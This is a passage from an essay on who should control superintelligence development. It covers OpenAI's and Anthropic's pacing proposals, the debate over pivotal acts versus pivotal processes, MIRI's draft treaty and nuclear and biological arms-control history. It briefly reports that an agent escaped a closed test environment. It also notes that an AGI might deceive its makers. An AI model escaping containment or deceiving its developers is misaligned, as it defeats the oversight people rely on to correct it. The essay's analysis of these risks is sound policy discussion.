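A developer that slows down alone falls behind rivals it considers less careful, so the developers have begun to ask for shared limits. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same.

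They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

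Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which outsiders could at least test. OpenAI also reports that it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent escaped a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

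Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but doubted that loss would work as a limit. Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so their models could keep getting more capable without breaching it.

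Anthropic has adopted a small limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports, citing Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

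A company can reasonably ask for a rule that it will not follow alone, because the rule would also hold back its rivals. Amodei calls Anthropic's unilateral 14-day wait a first small step. But if safety requires 60 days, that wait is less than a quarter of what is needed, which suggests that a custodian competing with rivals can take only a fraction of the caution it recommends.

### Handing decisions to the machines

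People who accept a careful company as custodian may assume that humans will keep making its decisions. In November 2026 people began to argue publicly about that assumption. Mills reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees now agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars, where people have less and less reason to drive once the cars are demonstrably safer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them think the handover would be good.

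Mills also listed remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*). His view on delegating tasks is mixed. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea"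 that month, so their stated positions are close. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

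Driving a taxi is fairly clearly a task, while distributing an economy's resources looks more like governing. AI research is much harder to classify because, although it is a task, it determines what the next systems will be able to do and how they will behave. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude was already writing over 90% of its codebase in September. Amodei accepts the difficulty and says that using AI too autonomously to build its successors may need limits.

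Amodei also wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. He meant this as a reason not to let AI govern, but a critic could use it against custody. A private company that develops a technology able to kill everyone, because it thinks the world is safer if careful people do it, is also putting security ahead of other people's say in the decision. Amodei's best answer is that Anthropic is asking for laws that would give the public that say, but until legislators pass them, the company is acting on its own judgment.

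### Shareholders or a government as custodian

Two proposals keep the idea of custody but widen the group. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) leaves the work with one or more companies, whose shares investors around the world could buy. The host country would set rules for responsible development and reduce the risk that foreigners' shares would be confiscated, and states could add international agreements where possible. Bostrom admits that the model is very imperfect, but argues that it is more practical than a national programme like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN, particularly if AGI is only a few years away, because companies, shares and stock exchanges already exist.

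Anthropic took a step in this direction when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Shares give outsiders part of the profits and perhaps some votes, and a foreign government has less reason to sabotage the leading company if its citizens own part of it. But people without savings would get nothing, although they face the same risk of extinction as the shareholders. Shareholders might also push the company to go faster, though Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the training delay and the waiting period. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or thought the delay too short to matter.

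The other proposal is a project run by a national government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that start-ups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies and should not command it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

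A government project could end the race among the country's developers by merging them, and state security services could guard the technology. Voters could also eventually remove the people in charge. The project might slow development by using its lead to proceed more carefully, or speed it up by bringing in public money and frightening other countries into racing harder. But it would put the technology in the hands of a head of government, and Torges thinks most of the risk of a tiny group controlling humanity's future comes from heads of government. For people in other countries, a foreign state would control the technology instead of a foreign company.

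### The charge that custody is a cover for ambition

Many people think developers talk about responsibility to make their pursuit of money and power look respectable. kouteiheika responds to Anthropic's "calculated bet" by saying that the real risk is the rich and powerful monopolising the technology behind closed doors. Landymore, writing about Altman's worry that AI is progressing too fast, wishes there were "someone who could do something about it". Some people are also suspicious of cooperation on safety, because leading competitors who agree to slow down can resemble a cartel. Yildirim found that many people suspected ulterior motives when the companies cited antitrust law as an obstacle.

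Altman acknowledges the temptation. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. In his principles, he likewise says that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power and that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI. But access to the technology does not give people control over it. A person who uses ChatGPT every day has no say in what OpenAI trains next, and the principles do not describe a process that would give them one.

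Amodei replies by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. He says that the company has kept warning about the risks and asking for regulation even though people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. The forgone revenue and the training delay are part of the same defence. Sacrifices like these are better evidence than statements, though outsiders cannot easily tell how large they are. They are also consistent with the most likely possibility, that the founders are both sincere and ambitious. Someone who believes that the world is safer if his company wins has a moral reason to pursue the same success he wants out of ambition, so he has little reason to notice which motive is guiding him.

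The request for binding legislation is the strongest part of the defence. A law with outside inspectors and real penalties would hold Anthropic to its promises even if its leaders' motives changed or shareholders replaced them with people who had never made those promises.

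## The view that only public institutions may take on the task

A law with inspectors would restrain a careful company, but people who hold the third position think the company had no right to take on the task at all. They can grant that governments often misjudge dangers and that a citizens' assembly would too. They object that a self-appointed group chooses the danger and the remedy, decides whether it is competent to apply that remedy, and judges its own results, so no one outside the group is responsible for catching its mistakes. When a government gets something badly wrong, an opposition party, a court, a newspaper or another state can at least say so and sometimes force a change.

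That objection would apply even to a group that never harmed anyone. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical objection in two posts from 2022. He argues that when a group plans to stop everyone else, the planning itself does damage.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch asks readers to imagine an institution that plans to get AGI first and use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counts anything that violates property or the norms of public communication as force, even if nobody is physically hurt. The institution might hack its competitors and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their chips. It might flood the media with machine-written campaigns until the law closes its competitors down, or just demonstrate one of these weapons and tell them to stop "or else".

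Such an institution has to hire people who will treat the rest of the world as an opponent, or who will at least tolerate colleagues who do. Critch expects this to cause trouble long before any AGI exists. Other organisations will sense the hostility and stop cooperating. Within the institution, an "us against the world" attitude will get harder to sustain as the staff grows and people leave for other employers, and colleagues will start to see a new hire who questions the plan as a possible defector. If the team ever has a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, and a team under that pressure will be badly placed to decide whether an AI is safe to run.

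The competitors also react. They will hear of the plan, if only from departing staff, and learn that somebody is prepared to invade their laboratories. Critch expects them to fear for their physical safety, race harder and take more risks. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the second of the posts, adds that a chief executive whose staff would break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether an employee will slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on him.

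Critch could not test these predictions on a real lab, since he believed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all rejected the idea. A milder version of the racing has happened anyway. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, and some of his staff later left because they wanted to be more careful than he was. Neither Google nor OpenAI had threatened anyone's chips. If doubt about a rival's care can produce two more competitors, an open plan of sabotage would presumably make the racing worse.

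One reader replied that a laboratory's initial attitude hardly matters, because once it has an aligned AGI it can ask the AGI whether to act alone, and the AGI will talk it out of a bad plan. That might lead to a good final decision, but the fear and the racing come in the years before it. A team that has rushed through those years is also more likely to be wrong about whether its AGI is aligned.

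### The gap in the argument

Critch says he heard the same argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

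He accepts the first two steps, except that in step 2 he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". Most of the disagreement comes from this change. If the world allows the other projects to continue, it could also stop them, but step 3 follows only if nobody except the group can act.

Critch thinks a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible. The outsiders can then help to bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to make every judgement itself at the last minute.

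He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that need no nuclear explosion, for use against an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is developing one recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building these weapons. A company has much more reason to fear a competitor with such a device than a public authority that has announced when it would use one. Letting an AGI design or carry out the attack is also dangerous, because the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

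Events since then partly support Critch's account of how outsiders change their minds. MIRI turned to policy partly because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. But the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 still lets them police themselves. Evidence has persuaded outsiders to pay attention, but so far it has moved the American government only as far as a voluntary agreement, which will discourage anyone who thinks there are two years left.

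### Many hands, and the force they would need

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", which reaches the same result through many steps by many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it.

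He thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would alarm others by trying to change everything alone, and no laboratory would need staff who think like "villains". He does not claim that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment, asking Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use on countries that refused. His own usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI, and he said he chose the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He argued that vague plans sound gentler because nobody has filled in the frightening parts. Another reader pointed out that a pulse emitter is probably a warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile, possibly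 into China or Russia.

This is a fair criticism of the immune system, but it is weaker against the idea of sharing out the work. Emitters that a country agrees to install on its own territory are different from identical emitters that a foreign company imposes, just as a police officer is different from a vigilante with the same gun. Yudkowsky does show that Critch cannot present a process as the non-coercive option, because somebody still has to deal with the countries that refuse.

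Rob Bensinger's objections are mostly about time. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group working out how to build one, and he expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so every additional committee uses up time that the careful project does not have. He also distinguishes two meanings of "safer", which are less likely to cause harm and less likely to be followed by harm. When the American drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from bad tests but left people exposed to far more harm from the virus. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts might likewise avoid causing harm itself while somebody else's AI kills everyone.

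The example is a good one, but it also supports the other side. The regulator's actions were public, critics complained loudly, and officials relaxed the policy within weeks. A laboratory that had secretly attacked every competitor because of a mistaken theory would have been harder to correct.

Bensinger also wants people to be able to discuss pivotal acts without being treated as villains. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one, stigmatising the idea might help a little in the other 90% of cases, but it gives up on the 10%. He estimated that, if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a process, and he offered to promote processes publicly if Critch and others would do the same for acts. Much of this is compatible with what Critch wants, because the harms he describes come from the laboratories, and a scholar can analyse pivotal acts in public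 while every laboratory refuses to plan one.

The remaining complaint was that nobody had described a process concrete enough to judge. One commenter thought the whole dispute depended on this, because the advantages of shared action don't matter if no form of it would work.

### Who decided what counts as the danger

Critch agrees with his opponents about what the danger is. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, question how a small field came to define that danger for everyone. Cremer and Kemp both worked in that field, at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge.

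They argue that the dominant framework in the study of existential risk, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable for people to become more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that the more happy lives there are, the better, whenever and wherever people live them. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future. Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, which express this outlook, had 1,046 citations together by May 2021, while one of the few papers to offer a different framework had 24.

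Bostrom's typology counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. So if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this very strange.

How a small group defines existential catastrophe affects what it might do. Suppose two groups each believed they may override everyone else to prevent such a catastrophe, and a worldwide ban on advanced AI looked permanent. A group concerned only with extinction might enforce the ban, while a group that also counted permanent stagnation as a catastrophe might sabotage it, and both could sincerely say they were protecting humanity's future.

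The paper gives some indication of how narrow the outlook is. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. The field's money came from a few technology fortunes. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, which a co-founder of Facebook had helped set up, had awarded $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI, though some of that went to risks that were not existential. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field is "decidedly elitist". They use a definition from Landemore, who later proposed the citizens' assembly on AI, in which an elite is a group with decision-making power whose members a random draw would be unlikely to produce. They also fear that the field's ideas could easily be misused to justify exceptional measures.

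They say that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Soares could add that his argument doesn't depend on any of the three beliefs. Almost everyone objects to being killed and to having their children killed, even if they have no opinion about simulated minds in distant galaxies. So the critique does little to weaken his moral premise.

It has more force against his confidence. Whether AI is likely to kill everyone, and which remedies people could live with, are matters of judgement, and like-minded people with the same few donors can easily share a blind spot. But the worry about extinction has spread well beyond them. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That supports taking the danger seriously, but it falls far short of the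 near-certainty that would justify a drastic act by a few.

### What members of the public say they want

If the field is unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to ask everyone else. The American poll that Austin cites found majorities for federal regulation and for a pause on both AI development and data-centre construction. Someone could support that pause because they dislike a data centre being built nearby, without having thought about extinction.

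The answers are decent evidence that many Americans want public control of AI, but they do little to settle the dispute between Critch and Soares. A person can want federal regulation and also hope that a careful company would act if regulation failed.

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement makes public support a separate condition from safety, so a company that solved alignment in secret would meet at most one of the two. The signatories chose themselves, so their number does not measure public opinion.

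Cremer and Kemp think surveys are a start, but they also want deliberation, in which people hear arguments before they answer. They note that people's answers about extinction and the far future depend heavily on how a survey frames the question. An assembly like Landemore's would give its members time to overcome the effect of the framing. It would also have to include people from outside the United States, whom an American poll leaves out.

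### A treaty that fills in the frightening parts

Yudkowsky's own organisation, MIRI, eventually produced the concrete process that Critch's readers had asked for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team (2025), sets out the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the halt through a two-member Executive Council and a technical body beneath it.

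The treaty limits training by counting arithmetic operations, since more capable models have generally needed more of them.

| Subject | What the draft requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty (Article I) | No state builds superintelligence or permits work that materially advances it | Each state, within its borders |
| Training (IV) | No new training run above 10²⁴ operations; runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission; smaller ones are free | American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse |
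| Chips (V–VII) | Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips moves to a monitored site within 120 days; inspectors also monitor chip factories | The technical body, subject to either power's veto |
| Research (VIII–IX) | No work on prohibited training methods or more efficient AI chips; officials interview researchers and monitor their employment | The technical body, subject to either power's veto |
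| Surprise inspections (X) | A state admits inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours | The council, unanimously |
| Force (XII) | As a last resort, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in any country | The state that attacks; the council reviews it |
| Amendments (XIV) | Changes bind every member | The council, unanimously |
| Withdrawal (XV) | A state gives 12 months' notice and gives up or disables its large AI clusters | The state that leaves, under supervision |

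Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full capacity, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be impractical. The upper limit of 10²⁴ is below what some 2025 models used (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing models, but developers could do only limited further training on those models.

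The research ban is the most intrusive part, and the limits on training depend on it because better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations, small enough to need no permission, would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid states to assist prohibited research, even by teaching or publishing it. They say they are "not excited" about restricting research but see no other way to make a halt last.

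They are equally open about violence. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen to countries that refused. Under Article XII, another state may attack them, but it must first try sanctions and diplomacy if there is time, must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. Whatever one thinks of these terms, a government can read them in advance and decide what to do, which it could not do with a laboratory's secret plan.

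The treaty's proponents accept that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and voluntary disclosure. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

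In August 2025 they assumed that running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They expected that monitoring what people use models for would require more invasive controls. Their assumption has become less plausible now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. If existing models now do a good part of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor their use as well.

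### Two governments are a small group too

For nearly everyone on Earth, a council of two foreign governments is still a small group. Other treaty members may attend a review conference every three years and may recommend amendments, which the council "is not obligated to adopt". The unanimity rule also protects the two powers from each other, because the draft doesn't exclude an accused state from the vote. China could block a surprise inspection in China, and if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, the council could condemn the attack only with American agreement.

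Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that the council can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve a change. They expect other powerful states to join it later. These reasons explain why the two countries each need a veto, but not why nobody else should have a vote. A rule could require the consent of both powers and of, say, two-thirds of the other members. Scher and colleagues model the council on the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 member states.

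Their reasoning is that the two governments get to decide because they have the capability and because a wider process would be slow. Soares said something similar about the people at ground zero.

The treaty is still a large improvement on a laboratory acting alone. Its rules are public, most states would join by choice (though under some pressure), and the two governments in charge distrust each other enough to watch each other closely. But that distrust protects outsiders only while it lasts. Once every other member had put its large AI clusters under their supervision, the two could agree to amend the treaty, exempt themselves and build superintelligence together. A member that objected would have to give up its clusters to leave, and would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence itself.

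The draft leaves open exactly when the halt should end, and this is the easiest decision to give everyone else a say in. The need for speed is a good reason to let two governments act against a secret project, but nobody needs to lift a ban on superintelligence within 24 hours. A vote of all the members, or an assembly like Landemore's, could take a year to decide.

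## Whether nations can control a dangerous technology together

MIRI's draft treaty assumes that governments can control a technology together, which Soares doubted in 2022. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom had already raised a similar doubt about dangerous inventions of any kind. Governments have tried to control several such inventions since 1945, with very mixed results.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

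Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning harmful in some ways but not catastrophic. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to Sundaram's summary, Bostrom thinks that humanity has avoided black balls mainly through luck and will eventually draw one.

Stated exactly, the hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits" what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore includes disasters from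 which humanity could recover. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
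- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Suppose anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people, and no police force could find them all in advance. A treaty between governments would do little by itself, because the bombers would be private individuals. Other dangers call for agreement between states. For example, two nuclear powers might each expect to win by striking first, or every country might gain by emitting a little more of a gas that ruins the climate for everyone.

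Bostrom considers some extreme remedies, including cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, and a world authority able to take decisive action. He does not advocate them, and Sundaram notes that he concedes such a system may not be "desirable all things considered". The hypothesis also does not specify who should have control. It could be a world body or one very powerful government, so accepting the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer a few people to all states.

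Sundaram objects that this way of thinking leaves only two options, central control or leaving scientists alone. People also steer technology through professional training, funding and shared norms. Bertrand Russell thought humanity needed a world government with a monopoly on military force, yet the Pugwash conferences on nuclear danger, which he helped to inspire, grew into a loose network of national groups. Norms can restrain scientists who want to act responsibly, but they do much less to restrain the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, or a government that thinks its rival is cheating.

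The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously without accepting it. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and thinks nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

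Nielsen argues that the fact that no accident has destroyed the world does not prove that there is no easy way to do it, because accidents cover only a tiny fraction of what is physically possible, whereas a person who understands chemistry or physics can search for the dangerous cases. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of burning the whole surface absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to do it.

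Nielsen also points out that vulnerability depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems have already been exposed to. Protective technology therefore has a large role. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones, but Nielsen notes that Bostrom leaves this mostly to altruism, while markets supply too little safety because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Nielsen would change the incentives, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harm they cause.

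That would help inside one country. Between countries, it is limited by the second feature of Bostrom's default condition, since heavy taxes on a country's own developers may push the work to a country without them. How much this matters depends on whether one careless country can endanger all the others.

### What a few can supply for everyone

Protection against a global danger is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts decide the outcome. His classes include these four:

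| Class | What decides the outcome | Example | Can a few countries supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Yes |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating smallpox | No, though they can help the others |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Only in part |
| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone holds back | Not acquiring nuclear weapons | No, unless they can compel the others |

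A best-effort good depends on the largest effort any country makes, a weakest-link good on the smallest, and a total-effort good on the sum of all countries' efforts.

NASA showed in 2022 that it could change a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful American mission would save everybody. Other countries would still want a say, because a mission that only partly succeeded could move the point of impact from one country to another.

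Smallpox could have spread again from any country that still had it. Rich countries had been free of it for decades before the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, but they could not have eradicated it by vaccinating more people at home. They could pay for vaccination elsewhere, and every country wanted to be rid of the disease. It is harder to pay governments not to develop a dangerous technology. A government that could build nuclear weapons may be most tempted to do so when its neighbours have promised not to.

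AI risk could fall into any of these classes. Soares treats survival as a best-effort good, since a single group with an aligned superintelligence could protect everyone. Alignment research is also a best-effort good if the group that succeeds publishes its method.

But if an aligned AI cannot reliably protect people from an unaligned one, survival depends on the least careful developer. If 20 developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%. Making one developer perfectly safe would reduce that only to about 17.4%. And if nobody knows a safe method, as Yudkowsky and Soares now believe, everyone able to build superintelligence has to refrain from building it.

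AI might instead do its damage gradually, with many companies each adding a little. A few large companies could then reduce the harm by behaving better, but could not end it.

The case for a few people acting alone is therefore strongest if a single AI could protect everyone, and whether one could is partly a technical question. If it could not, a small group would have to compel everyone else to stop, or be the only people able to build the technology. The second possibility has a partial precedent, since in 1946 one country had all the atomic bombs in the world.

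### The Baruch Plan

The American government knew it could not keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs, because civilian and military nuclear work share most of their steps. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would at least know and have time to respond.

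Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added a demand that violators face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, then work out the details of control. He refused to give up the veto. In July, while the delegates were still talking, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

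The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps was an obstacle. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Matching each step of inspection with the destruction of some bombs might have partly solved this. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had spies inside the American one, so probably no version would have satisfied him.

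### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, nine nations have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, is an unequal bargain. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any, and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament "in good faith". The five have not kept their part well. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but none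 of the five has disarmed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance by accounting for nuclear material, which works because the material is hard to make. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes plants that are difficult to hide. The energy itself is inexpensive by comparison. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne bomb would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

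International control of nuclear weapons is difficult but not impossible. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a protocol giving inspectors wider access to countries that accept it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

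The treaty only partly explains the low number of nuclear-armed states. Kennedy was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, partly so that they would act to prevent it. The United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. But a government finds it easier to do without the bomb when inspectors can show that its neighbours are doing the same. States that had no say over the American or Soviet arsenals still joined the treaty, because they gained more from each other's restraint than they lost by accepting an unfair rule.

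### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins for weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, was one of the three governments that formally keep it, and used it as cover for a secret weapons programme. Around the time the convention came into force, the Soviet leadership was setting up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that worked on weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American experts argued for years about whether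 to believe them. A scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments an inside account, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Biological laboratories are harder to inspect than nuclear plants, because they can use the same equipment to grow a vaccine or a weapon and can destroy their stocks quickly. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

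The ban has done some good. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, and any that wants them has to work in secret. But one well-resourced member violated it on an enormous scale for almost two decades, and other governments confirmed this only because people inside the programme told them.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

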